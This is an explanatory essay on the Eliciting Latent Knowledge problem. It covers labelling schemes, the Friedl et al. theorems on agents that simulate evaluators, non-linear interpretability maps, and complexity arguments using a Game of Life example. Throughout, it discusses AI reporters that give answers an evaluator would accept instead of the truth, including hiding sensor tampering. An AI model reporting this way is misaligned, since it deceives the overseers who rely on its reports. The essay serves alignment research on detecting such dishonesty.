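Christiano and colleagues think label errors are probably not the fundamental obstacle. Training could produce the human simulator even with perfect labels, so they want to solve that case first. A method that favoured the faithful translator given perfect labels would also tolerate some errors, though nobody can say how many before seeing the method. Yudkowsky thinks errors matter more. He expects that for a powerful enough AI, the best predictor of the labels will always be one that models the person giving them.

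The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to train a faithful translator, any rate well below 1 in 10,000 will do. If it takes a billion, people may have to label all of them without a mistake. Christiano and colleagues expect the hardest cases to need a lot of data, because the translator is then complex relative to the predictor. Making the reporter learn faster would help, but some ways of doing so are risky. For example, a reporter that shares parameters with the predictor may learn quickly by reusing the predictor's model of people, which is what a human simulator needs.

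They suggest several ways to reduce errors or their effects, including a more forgiving loss. For each answer A, the system generates an alternative A′, and the loss penalizes A only if a person is confident that it is unambiguously worse than A′. This removes the penalty for unusual wording. The loss works poorly for probabilities, because if the diamond turns out to be in the room, a person can't conclude from that one outcome that a forecast of 10% was unambiguously worse than one of 90%. Asking about one sampled history at a time, in which the diamond either is or isn't there, avoids this problem.

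Another approach is to train an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be wrong. An AI that can predict both the truth and the labeller's judgement should find this fairly easy. The labeller can then decline to judge doubtful cases, which does no harm as long as enough clear ones remain. But a sufficiently sophisticated critic might be able to make people doubt anything.

Extreme care might bring the error rate down to 1 in a billion, but taking that much care over every label could cost too much. If only a few bad labels tip training towards the human simulator, the designers could try to find them with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's answers would change if one training example had counted for more or less. They would set aside some questions on which the two reporters disagree, look for the labels that most affect the answers to those questions, and discard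 or recheck those labels.

This works best when training would favour the faithful translator if the labels had no errors. If training would not favour it even then, the search may find no outliers, because the reporter can be a human simulator even when every label is correct.

### Labels from the person who ran the vault

One could instead try to label cases that would fool an observer. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a trusted person operate the vault and try to deceive the people watching. The operator, who knows the plan, then writes the labels.

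Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of those, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator labels the camera as tampered with. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, while the faithful translator gets it right, provided the predictor detected the tampering.

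But the operator's trick still belongs to the human model of the world, because the observer could have followed it if someone had explained it. A reporter that reasons within that model more thoroughly than the observer did, checking all hundred weaknesses, will notice that the log fits number 9. This reporter gets the operator's labels right but is still a human simulator. It is close to the HumanAnswer rule, which assumes perfect reasoning from the human's own beliefs.

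Perfect reasoning can be impossible in practice. If the operator encrypts a message, even someone with the same knowledge might take an astronomically long time to decrypt it. The counterexample therefore uses a reporter that reasons only as well as it can. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor identified the operator's trick, this reporter could too, and that if the predictor missed it, the faithful translator would also get the label wrong. They say the argument has subtleties because it depends on how hard the reasoning is.

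The two reporters give different answers when the SmartVault's AI uses something that no person knows. It might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. A human operator could choose the same actions only by luck, and would then be as surprised as any observer. So a reporter that predicts the operator's label would not report the tampering. Such a reporter could also generalise in stranger ways. The best explanation for a log that no human operator would plausibly produce might be that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

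### Labels from people with AI assistants

If the transistor trick works because people don't know enough physics, AI systems could help them learn more. Christiano and colleagues have in mind methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks hard tasks into pieces small enough for people to check. These methods may have serious problems, but Christiano and colleagues assume that the methods work and that the AI systems honestly teach people as much as they can.

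The operator could then exploit the new physics and label the results correctly. A simulator of the original, less informed human would mislabel these results, however well it reasoned.

The difficulty is how much compute training would take. Gradient descent adjusts the predictor's parameters in whatever way improves its forecasts, whereas people change their model of the world in steps they can understand. There's no particular reason why both should need the same effort to acquire the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. A future version that could also explain why a protein folds the way it does might take much more compute to train.

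"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls for a method that needs only a little more computation than training the same AI without it, since otherwise people would have an incentive to use the unsafe version. Within that budget, the assistants may be able to pass on only part of the predictor's knowledge. A reporter that reasons within the best human model the budget allows would then fit every label and still miss tricks that depend on the rest of that knowledge.

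This counterexample is plausible but unproven. Christiano and colleagues admit that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. The counterexample also doesn't apply if resource use doesn't matter.

### Labels from the best model that a search can find

The third scheme, imitative generalisation, tries to close this gap by giving people the benefits of gradient descent directly. It searches over possible changes to the human's model of the world. For each change, a trained model predicts what forecasts people would make if they accepted it. The search then picks the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. People adopt that change, use their revised model of the world to operate the vault, and write the labels.

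The hope is that the search adds variables for transistors and leaves "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. People could then see that the memory reads had corrupted the camera and still say whether the diamond was in the room.

But the search rewards accurate predictions of observations, and the model that predicts best may have no variables for "diamond" and "robber". The penalty on improbable changes discourages a move to such a model, but a large enough gain in accuracy outweighs it.

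People who adopt such a model can label only the observations, and both reporters already give the same answers about those. To label anything else, they would need a rule that computes the value of "diamond" from the new variables. That rule is a translation map of the same kind as c, which the labels were meant to help find.

This scheme fails because of ontology mismatch. The schemes with the operator and the assistants fail because people don't know enough. Here, people have a model that may contain all the relevant information, but they can't apply their own words to it. If the search instead kept the word "diamond" but changed its meaning, people would keep labelling with confidence, and the faithful translator would lose points whenever it used the word in its old sense.

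Christiano and colleagues want a method that still works when AI systems quickly build broad models of the world that nobody understands. They therefore do not rely on confining the search to narrow subjects, such as how transistors behave, and leaving everyday concepts to people.

### Simulators of better evaluators

These attempts show that there are more than two possible reporters. A reporter could simulate a hurried observer, a careful one, an ideal reasoner with today's human knowledge, or people who have learned a great deal from AI assistants. Better labels rule out some of these, but a reporter that simulates whoever wrote the labels always fits them.

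After the 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest that drew 197 proposals. Some of them tried to use a sequence of evaluators, which the center's *ELK prize results* writes as H(1), H(2) and so on. The evaluators are increasingly careful or well informed, and their judgements eventually converge on the truth. These proposals train a reporter on labels from H(1) to H(N), in the hope that it will generalise to the truth.

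A model trained on labelled answers could learn to simulate some later evaluator H(M) instead of translating faithfully. Suppose the labels come from five evaluators and are all correct, but a later evaluator, H(12), would still miss the transistor trick. A simulator of H(12) fits all the labels. If it is simpler and faster than the faithful translator, nothing in training favours the translator.

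The designers might fix this by tagging each label with the number of the evaluator who wrote it. If the early evaluators make mistakes that H(12) would not, a simulator of H(12) predicts their labels badly, so the reporter has to learn how the answer depends on the number. The designers can then ask for the answer with a very large number as the tag. But the simplest way to predict tagged labels may be to model how people produced them. If no real process could have produced a label tagged 1,000, such a model might treat the tag as an accident, and the designers would learn nothing about the diamond from its answer.

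Designers could instead keep the harder labels for a test. *A Problem and Three Ideas*, also by Christiano, describes a simple labelling process and a more complex one that catches its errors. In the first, inefficient version of the idea, designers train a model on questions where the two processes agree, test it on harder questions where they disagree, and start again from scratch if it fails. Christiano explains in the comments that the two processes must agree exactly on the training questions, or a model that predicts the simple process will score better than an honest one wherever the simple labels are wrong. The test excludes models that simulate the simple process, but a model that simulates the complex process would pass.

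Designers could also try to get the truth without asking an evaluator. In a computer simulation of the vault, the program records where the diamond is. The Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone could build simulations varied and realistic enough, and if training also uses real data, a reporter might translate faithfully in the simulations and predict what people would conclude elsewhere. The Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes another hope, that if an AI tampers with one sensor, people could deploy others, or run experiments, that reveal something suspicious. Labels from an extra sensor rule out reporters that ignore what it would show, but they still fit a reporter that predicts what people would conclude from all the sensors together.

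How much this matters depends on how good the best simulator is. The Alignment Research Center uses "human simulator" as shorthand for the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps people train another, and so on. It concedes that a simulator of this limit might be too slow or too complex for training to find, or might answer every question correctly. If it did answer every question correctly, it would not matter that the labels fail to single out the faithful translator.

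### Two theorems about evaluators

Friedl and colleagues prove formal versions of both points, that predictable mistakes favour the simulator and that perfect labels do not single out the faithful translator. They represent the environment as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and the utility that training rewards. An agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change in the environment's probabilities that the theorem considers. An evaluator makes a best guess about the right answer, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

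In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Developers can check an answer about the reported temperature, but nobody measures sunshine. Sunshine affects the measurements, so both the AI and the developers can infer something about it, but feedback can't depend on it directly.

If the AI and the evaluator see the same reports and reason equally well, they reach the same conclusion, and simulating the evaluator does no harm. Their conclusions can differ if, for example, the wind gauge gets stuck on "no wind" and only the AI knows. In the paper's version, the answers are checked against observations from a different station, so the AI does best to ignore the stuck gauge. If the evaluator trusted the gauge instead, the AI would do best to answer "no wind".

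By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. An agent has to give that verdict to get the highest score. The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet the conditions of Richens and Everitt's 2024 result.

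The paper's other main example shows how much this definition allows. An agent learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the engineer overlooks a certain kind of bug 30% of the time. The engineer's most likely verdict on code with that bug is still "incorrect", so the honest answer still scores best. If the engineer overlooks it 70% of the time, "correct" scores best. Under the logarithmic score, a reporter gives probabilities, so it would score better by predicting even the 30% of mistaken labels. Agents in this paper give only a single answer.

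If an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent (Theorem 5.2). In the code example, every training label is correct, but the engineer would miss the subtle failures in some adversarial code. Reporting whether the code is correct and reporting what the engineer would say are both optimal in training, but they give different answers on the adversarial code.

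The proof uses two utility functions, one that rewards the most probable answer and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. In training, both make the same policies optimal. An agent that pursues agreement everywhere is therefore robustly capable in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. Once the evaluator starts making mistakes, this agent repeats them.

### Training that is not indifferent

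The theorem assumes that a strategy is indifferent between two agents, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, it may output either. It follows almost immediately that the strategy may output the wrong one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, or which agent real training tends to produce.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour" can produce an honest agent with certainty. But even when the loss depends only on behaviour, training can favour one agent over another that scores equally well, because of the architecture, the starting parameters or gradient descent itself. This is called inductive bias. If developers knew that this bias reliably favoured honest agents, their strategy would not be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply.

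All learning needs some bias of this kind, since the same proof works for goals unrelated to honesty. A classifier that recognises cats until a certain date and then calls everything a dog also fits all the photographs taken before that date. Christiano and colleagues ignore a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana", because they think realistic regularisation would exclude it. The human simulator is harder to dismiss, because it follows a natural rule that describes how the labels were produced.

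Christiano writes in *A naive alignment strategy* that many optimistic machine-learning researchers seemed to him to expect smart enough models to generalise by honestly reporting what they believe. Theorem 5.2 is compatible with that view, but it shows that the labels can't justify it, so the justification has to come from some other feature of training.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share all their variables, so their result shows that labels can fail to single out the honest agent even when there is nothing to translate, for instance if an AI thinks exactly as people do but sees more. With shared variables, an honest reporter only has to look up the right variable, and a mild preference for simple reporters might be enough to select it. Under ontology mismatch, the honest reporter also has to translate, so a preference for simplicity can no longer be relied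 on to select it.

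## Why inspecting the network does not by itself single it out either

Labels constrain only a reporter's answers. The SmartVault's owner also has the predictor, and can in principle read every number inside it, change any of them and observe the effects. Even with this access, the owner cannot determine which internal state means that the diamond is gone without a map from states to meanings. If that map can be arbitrarily complicated, the same network will fit almost any account of the world.

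### Four states and 24 maps

Suppose the predictor has four internal states, numbered 1 to 4. The human's model has two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the diamond is in the room and one for whether someone has hacked the camera. These variables have four combinations of values, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match the states one to one with the combinations.

People can tell what is happening when the camera works, which lets them label states 1 and 2. In states 3 and 4, a hacked camera shows a recording of the diamond, and nobody can tell which of the two is the theft. Two maps remain:

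| Predictor's state | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | diamond, working camera | diamond, working camera |
| 2 | empty room, working camera | empty room, working camera |
| 3 | diamond, hacked camera | empty room, hacked camera |
| 4 | empty room, hacked camera | diamond, hacked camera |

Access to the predictor's internals may show which map is right. If repairing the camera takes the predictor from state 3 to state 1 and from state 4 to state 2, map A must be right, because a repair neither adds nor removes a diamond.

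Now suppose that nobody can undo the hack. Every hour, state 1 leads to state 3 with probability 1% and to state 4 with probability 1%, and the predictor never leaves states 2, 3 or 4. Let σ be the operation that swaps states 3 and 4. The swap leaves every transition probability unchanged, so it is a symmetry of the dynamics:

T′(σ(s′)) = σ(T′(s′)).

If a map c commutes with the dynamics, then

c(σ(T′(s′))) = c(T′(σ(s′))) = T(c(σ(s′))),

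so swapping the states before applying c gives another map that commutes just as well. However long one watches the predictor run, maps A and B fit equally.

The sensor readings might show which map is correct, since an ideally compressed predictor distinguishes two states only if they lead to different observations. For example, a voltage log might read slightly higher in state 3. But people who don't know how a theft would affect the voltage still couldn't rule out either map.

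The number of maps grows very quickly with the number of variables. A predictor with ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 states. If people can label half of them, there are still 512! ways to match up the rest, a number with 1,167 digits.

### Interpretations that make the labels true

The problem also arises in a more general form in logic. A sentence in a formal language is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns its words to things in some domain. Logicians call this model-theoretic truth. In our case, the sentences are the labelled answers and the domain is the inside of the predictor, so training a translator amounts to searching for an interpretation that makes them true.

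Being true under some interpretation is a weak requirement. The intended interpretation assigns "diamond" to whatever the predictor uses to represent diamonds. Another might assign it to whatever represents eggs, and reassign the other words to compensate. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians can construct one from the sentences themselves. A reporter could therefore work out what the labeller would say and then construct an interpretation under which the predictor's state means exactly that, provided the state has enough distinct parts.

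So the difficulty would remain even if designers could guarantee that the reporter only ever translates. The predictor can't object to a bad translation the way speakers of either language can when someone translates between two human languages.

The argument is strongest if the reporter may use a new dictionary for every question. A single dictionary for all states and all questions is much harder to scramble, because each new label might expose the scrambling unless it follows logically from earlier labels. The argument also shows only that bad dictionaries exist, not that they are short or that training would find them.

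### Any algorithm in any network

Interventions add to the evidence because they test what the predictor's states do as well as which sentences they make true. The indirect map c* failed such a test on the hacked camera, but only because we had already decided which change inside the predictor counted as repairing the camera. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers are free to choose that correspondence.

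Researchers start with a network and a proposed algorithm with named intermediate variables. An alignment map re-describes the activity of each layer in new coordinates, without losing information, and some of these coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables. To test the map, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the coordinates for one variable from the second run into the first, convert the result back into ordinary activity, and let the network finish. The output should match what the algorithm would produce on the first input if that variable had taken its value from the second. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of cases in which it does.

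Sutter and colleagues prove that some alignment map passes every test of this kind, whatever the algorithm, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- From every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
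- The network gives the right answers, and so does the algorithm.

The proof works because the activity in a layer identifies the input, so the map can keep all the information it needs in the spare coordinates. Copying coordinates between runs creates only countably many combinations that no input would produce, while uncountably many patterns of activity lead to any given output. The map can therefore act as an enormous lookup table, pairing each new combination with its own pattern that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

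In the hacked camera example, two algorithms could make the same forecasts using different variables. One has a variable for whether memory reads have corrupted the camera. The other has a variable called "cat in the room", which it sets to "yes" whenever the footage will show a cat. If the assumptions hold, both algorithms fit the same predictor perfectly. Someone who had found only the map for the second algorithm would read "cat in the room" off the predictor's state when the footage showed a cat but the room was empty, and every intervention would seem to confirm that reading.

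### Reading an algorithm into an untrained network

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They compared linear maps, which most interpretability researchers use, with non-linear maps computed by a small invertible network.

One task was to decide, given four lists of numbers, whether the first two lists match each other if and only if the last two do. In a small network trained on this task, linear maps found the two intermediate comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, so the linear result does not by itself show that the third layer no longer represents the comparisons separately. But non-linear maps also reached over 80% in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

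The other task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage of its training.

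A network with random weights has not been trained to represent who gave a mango to whom. But it preserves the differences between sentences, and the map has parameters of its own, so the map can learn to work out the answer from those differences. A high score for a flexible map is therefore little evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

Two results show the limits of this flexibility. The maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. On the list-matching task, the researchers tried an algorithm that copies the first list into its intermediate variable. The non-linear map never scored above 55% with 1.28 million training examples, but it scored over 99% with 1,000. The perfect map in the theorem probably exists here, but it is too complicated for a map of this size to learn, except by memorising a small set of examples.

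So testing on new kinds of cases can expose an invented interpretation. But the SmartVault's owner can use this test only where people know the right answer, and they don't know it for undetectable hacks, which are the new cases that matter.

### Restricting the map

The usual remedy is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps did much better at separating networks that could do the name task from networks that couldn't. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding that the model represents the order of the names linearly, though they find that conclusion tempting. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task.

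A restriction to linear maps can also exclude the right answer. In the earlier predictor, a diamond is present exactly when two particular nodes are equal. No linear function of two yes-or-no nodes can test whether they are equal, although the rule fits in one short sentence. Real networks also have some non-linear structure. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found language models representing the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix.

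One could instead limit the map's description length, which would allow circles, helices and tests of equality. This restriction is better, but it still assumes that the true translation is short. If it is long, the search will return a short map that is wrong or no map at all. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma: without an assumption about how networks encode information, there is no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise studying the trade-off case by case. That is sensible for studying existing networks, but it is little help to someone who wants a guarantee that covers every way the predictor might represent the world.

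### When the translation is longer than the predictor

Christiano and colleagues came to a similar view of interpretability in 2021. In the easiest case they consider, a single neuron tracks whether there is a diamond in the room. Researchers could find it by looking through the neurons, or could train a reporter that is penalized for reading many neurons. Either way, researchers might mistakenly pick a neuron that tracks whether a human would think there is a diamond, but its connections to other neurons could reveal the mistake.

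The problem is hard when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, and hardest when that function is more complex than the predictor. This could happen if the predictor simulates a few simple physical laws, and most of the complexity is in specifying which arrangements of matter count as diamonds or thieves. In such cases, Christiano and colleagues write, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that researchers are looking for.

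Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the predictor's program takes a million bits and the map takes ten million. A map that long may be long enough to contain a complete human model of vaults and thieves, and could use the predictor's state mainly to look up the footage. Its length wouldn't distinguish it from the faithful translation, which is just as long.

Researchers would then have to choose between interpretations in other ways. They could check whether their readings of different parts of the network agree, and judge which interpretation's concepts are least likely to be made up. Christiano and colleagues point out that such judgements amount to regularisers. Anyone who could state them fully could also use them to train a reporter, so they think inspecting a network and training a reporter involve much the same problem. Unless the judgements are stated fully, nobody knows whether methods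 that work on today's networks will keep working on more capable ones.

### Many concepts at once

One reply is that people never have to interpret a concept in isolation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons about quarks, and someone who knows only that diamond is a rare, hard, sparkly configuration of quarks found in the earth's mantle. These facts might be enough to pick out one function of the predictor's state. People could then use everything else they know about diamonds to test whether they had found the right function.

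This reply has force, but how much depends on the number of candidate maps. As a rough estimate, suppose each known relation between concepts has a one in ten chance of holding under a wrong map, independently of the others. Twenty relations would almost certainly eliminate all 23 wrong maps in the four-state example, if nothing in the dynamics made two maps equivalent. With 512! candidates, the same twenty relations would leave about 10¹¹⁴⁶ wrong maps. If we consider only maps that take at most 100 bits to describe, there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ candidates, and 35 relations would almost certainly be enough. For maps of up to a million bits, it would take about 300,000 independent relations, and people may not know that many.

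Consistency and simplicity therefore work well together when the true translation is short. But the count treats wrong maps as passing each test by luck. The human simulator passes because it derives all its answers from one human account of the footage, so its claims that there is a cat, that the camera works and that nobody has touched the software all agree.

Researchers could also inspect the network throughout training, starting when it is still small enough to understand, and follow each representation as it changes. In the four-state example, they might see state 3 split off from an earlier, coarser state. But if an early predictor predicted only whether the screen would show a diamond, it would have used one state for what later became states 1, 3 and 4. The history would then show that all three involve a diamond on the screen, which people already knew.

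Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about asking why an interpretation is consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room one minute to be there the next. Under a faithful translation, this might hold because the predictor has a neuron for each of the two moments and a strong connection between them. Under the human simulator, it holds largely because the reporter searches for a consistent explanation of the footage. If researchers could trace the consistency to its source, they could discount any that the reporter had produced itself. This was probably the approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues in 2021, but they had no good definition of a "reason" or way to use one in training.

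Repeating an analysis on an untrained network is a crude test of this kind. If the map works equally well there, the structure came from the map. But a human simulator attached to a trained predictor would pass, because it depends on what the predictor has learned about the footage and adds only the conclusion that the diamond is safe.

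## Whether the translator must grow more complex than the human simulator

A preference for simple reporters would help a great deal if the faithful translation were short, and there is reason to expect this because the translator only has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. The human simulator has to infer what is happening from the footage, so it needs the concepts and also everything people believe about how they are connected, such as what thieves do and how cameras fail.

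Christiano and colleagues try to strengthen this intuition. Designers could train a reporter to answer just one question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A translator for that question needs only a few definitions, while a simulator still needs most of the human model, because almost anything people know might affect what they conclude from the footage. Even one trustworthy answer would be useful, since designers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

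The penalty on complexity could take many forms. For example, weight decay pulls a network's parameters towards zero, and early stopping ends training before the network has fitted every detail of the training data. Christiano and colleagues don't choose one, because they think one counterexample defeats essentially all of them.

### The argument

1. To answer as a person would, the simulator must specify the human's model, a method of inference, and a way to read the predicted observations from the predictor's state.
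2. The length of this specification depends on the human. It stays the same however large the predictor becomes.
3. The translator must specify the map c.
4. The length of c can grow with the predictor, and there is no obvious upper bound.
5. So beyond some size of predictor, the translator is longer than the simulator, even for a single question.
6. If both reporters fit the labels equally well, a penalty on complexity then selects the simulator.

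The argument needs only one family of predictors for which c keeps growing, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however training shapes the predictor. The growth is necessary because if c were long but stopped growing, it might still be shorter than the simulator.

### A world made of cells

Christiano and colleagues use their Game of Life example to compare the two lengths. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The predictor has learned these rules, which are the physics of the imagined world. Its state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid, from which it removes any history that doesn't fit the observations.

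The humans count live cells in grids of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts with a short table of objects:

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | varies | grows and shrinks at random | two objects collide |
| Stable | varies | stays still | Active settles on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | stays still | Active decays to it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | moves back and forth | Active decays to it on 3% of steps |
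| C | 6–8 | flickers between sizes | Active decays to it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | moves along rows or columns at speed 2 | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

"Active" and "Stable" cover anything the humans find confusing. D is the pattern that players of the game call a glider. Its five cells reappear one square across and one square down after four steps. The humans don't know a D's shape, but they know how many cells it has and how it moves, so they can predict that a D at (4, 10) at time 30 will be at (5, 11) at time 34.

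Suppose someone asks how likely a certain place is to contain a D at a certain time. The translator has to store the cell patterns, because it looks up the one for D and adds up the probabilities of the predictor's histories that have this pattern at that place and time. The simulator turns each history into counts, uses a stored table to work out what someone who knew only that table would infer from those counts, and averages the results.

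If the objects were larger, the patterns would take up space in proportion to their number of cells. The table would grow much more slowly, because a huge spaceship still has only one size and one speed.

Made-up numbers can illustrate where the translator becomes longer than the simulator. Suppose each of the objects A to E fits in an n-by-n box of cells, and the translator uses one bit per cell, or 5n² bits in all. Suppose the simulator needs 2,000 bits for the table and the method of inference, plus 2 log₂ n bits for the size of each object.

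| Width of the box, n | Translator, bits | Simulator, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 2,033 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,043 |
| 21 | 2,205 | 2,044 |
| 1,000 | 5,000,000 | 2,100 |

For small objects like those in the table, the dictionary intuition is right and the translator is much shorter than the simulator. The simulator becomes shorter at n = 21. A more complicated human model would only raise this threshold. If the model took a billion bits, the crossover would come at a width of about 14,000 cells.

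*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* gives an earlier version of the example, which shows what could go wrong if training then selected the simulator. People see cell counts for blocks ten million cells wide and sort what they see into still life, gliders and randomly changing "soup". They build thick walls of still life to protect something. An adversary could turn part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell count, then pass through it. A reporter that infers objects from the counts would still report that the wall was intact.

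### Large patterns with short descriptions

The figure of 5n² bits treats each object as an arbitrary pattern, one with no description much shorter than a full list of its cells. Most patterns are like this. There are 2^(n²) ways to fill the box but far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one pattern in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than that list.

But the concepts people use aren't a random sample of patterns. "Still life" means any pattern that the rules leave unchanged, and this definition is just as short for a pattern of 10¹⁴ cells as for one of four. So the number of cells in an object doesn't determine how long its translation has to be.

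A pattern that people often encounter also cannot be entirely arbitrary relative to the predictor's model. A random grid would almost never produce a given pattern of a million cells, so if the pattern keeps appearing, either the rules favour it or the world started with copies of it. In the second case, an accurate predictor has to include those copies in its distribution over starting states.

The translator could identify a common pattern by its position in a list of all patterns of the same size, ordered by how often they occur in the predictor's model, most common first. At most a million patterns can each account for a millionth or more of all occurrences, so a pattern that common is among the first million on the list, and its position takes at most 20 bits to specify. The translator would need only this number, the pattern's size and the instructions for compiling the list, even if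 the pattern had a million cells.

Compiling the list would take an enormous amount of computation, though, and an ordinary penalty might not reward the short description. Weight decay depends on the reporter's actual parameters, not on the shortest program that could generate them. The translator does better if the predictor stores a copy of the pattern where the reporter can read it directly.

### Whether the difference can grow without limit

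In another example from the 2021 report, a predictor models the physical world at a low level, and someone asks how many people are in the room. As the predictor's description moves from rigid bodies down to molecules, atoms and fields, the translator has to work through more layers to reach the concept of a person. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't very realistic and that the progression can't continue indefinitely, because the physical world has only finite complexity.

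The translator may also grow only modestly before it stops growing. The rule for building molecules out of atoms is the same everywhere, so a larger room gives the translator more atoms to check but doesn't make it longer. To use made-up numbers, four layers at 10,000 bits each would add only 40,000 bits, which is probably little compared with everything people know. Christiano and colleagues themselves think that a deep mismatch in physics is unlikely, and that if there were one, the right translation would be relatively easy to pick out.

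Messy models are more likely to make c grow without limit. The network trained on orbits seemed to follow a different formula for the force in each sample of solar systems. If a predictor had 1,000 rules of thumb and each needed its own 1,000-bit translation, c would take a million bits, and every new rule would lengthen it. Christiano and colleagues think translation may already be quite complex for existing networks, but that isn't evidence about how quickly c grows.

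The simulator's length may not stay fixed either. If designers spend more on training, labellers can learn more from AI assistants, and a simulator then has to model better-informed people. When a reader raised this objection, Christiano agreed that this effect exists, but he thought there might be a fixed limit to the complexity of the best model people can reach by doing science. The assistants might also share most of their parameters with the predictor, in which case a simulator could reuse those parameters without becoming much longer.

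The simulator could also be much shorter than the argument assumes if it reused the predictor's own model of people. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because preventing such reuse wouldn't solve the problem. The reporter could still learn its own model of people, and that might be simpler than translating.

### A limit set by the predictor

In a comment written after the report, Christiano suggested that the translator might have a limit after all. He thought it could become arbitrarily complex as the predictor did, but doubted that it could become arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. If a predictor "knows" only what it uses to reduce its loss, then the translator may need no more than the complexity of the relevant part of the predictor, plus a term that depends only on the human's model. He was discussing computational complexity, but the same suggestion can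 be made about length:

length of translator ≤ length of predictor + a term for the human model.

In Christiano's illustration, the reporter might have 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, so learning both would be only slightly harder than learning the predictor alone.

Even if the translator's length is only a small fixed fraction of the predictor's, a complexity penalty eventually favors the human simulator as the predictor grows. Suppose the simulator takes a billion bits and the translator is always 0.1% as long as the predictor. Once the predictor exceeds a trillion bits, the translator exceeds a billion, and the simulator is shorter.

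The limit is also difficult to reconcile with the hardest case for interpretability, in which a predictor simulates a few simple laws and the translation is longer than the predictor. Under the limit, the extra length would have to come from the human term, but in the Game of Life example the human table contains no shapes and the laws fit in three lines. Unless the predictor stores the shapes in its distribution over starting states, a short translator would have to derive them from the table and the laws.

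### Christiano's good and bad models

Before the report, Christiano compared the two reporters, taking into account how much each can reuse. He built on an earlier scheme meant to let a faithful translator save as much complexity elsewhere as it adds.

In that scheme's illustrative numbers, the predictor takes N bits, a faithful reporter takes another 10,000, and a reporter that uses the predictor's own model of people takes only 1,000. A simple penalty prefers the last by 9,000 bits. But suppose that only one in 2^10,000 of the possible models of people would answer a rich set of questions correctly. Once training has specified the faithful reporter, it can require the predictor's people to agree with it on those questions, which saves 10,000 bits in describing them. A system with both reporters then costs

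N + 10,000 + 1,000 − 10,000 = N + 1,000 bits,

the same as the system that only predicts human answers.

Ontology mismatch gives the human simulator a similar way to reduce its complexity. Christiano compared two complete systems that both start from the AI's world model W′, with the details of human behaviour left blank, and include a rule, Answer, that turns beliefs into words.

The good system then chooses c so that the predicted human answers agree with IntendedAnswer on questions where people are known to be right.

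The bad system instead specifies the human's world model W, and fills in the blank so that the predicted human answers agree with HumanAnswer. It doesn't have to specify all of W from scratch, because W and W′ describe the same world. For example, the two models should make roughly the same predictions about observations in the training set, which rules out most candidates for W.

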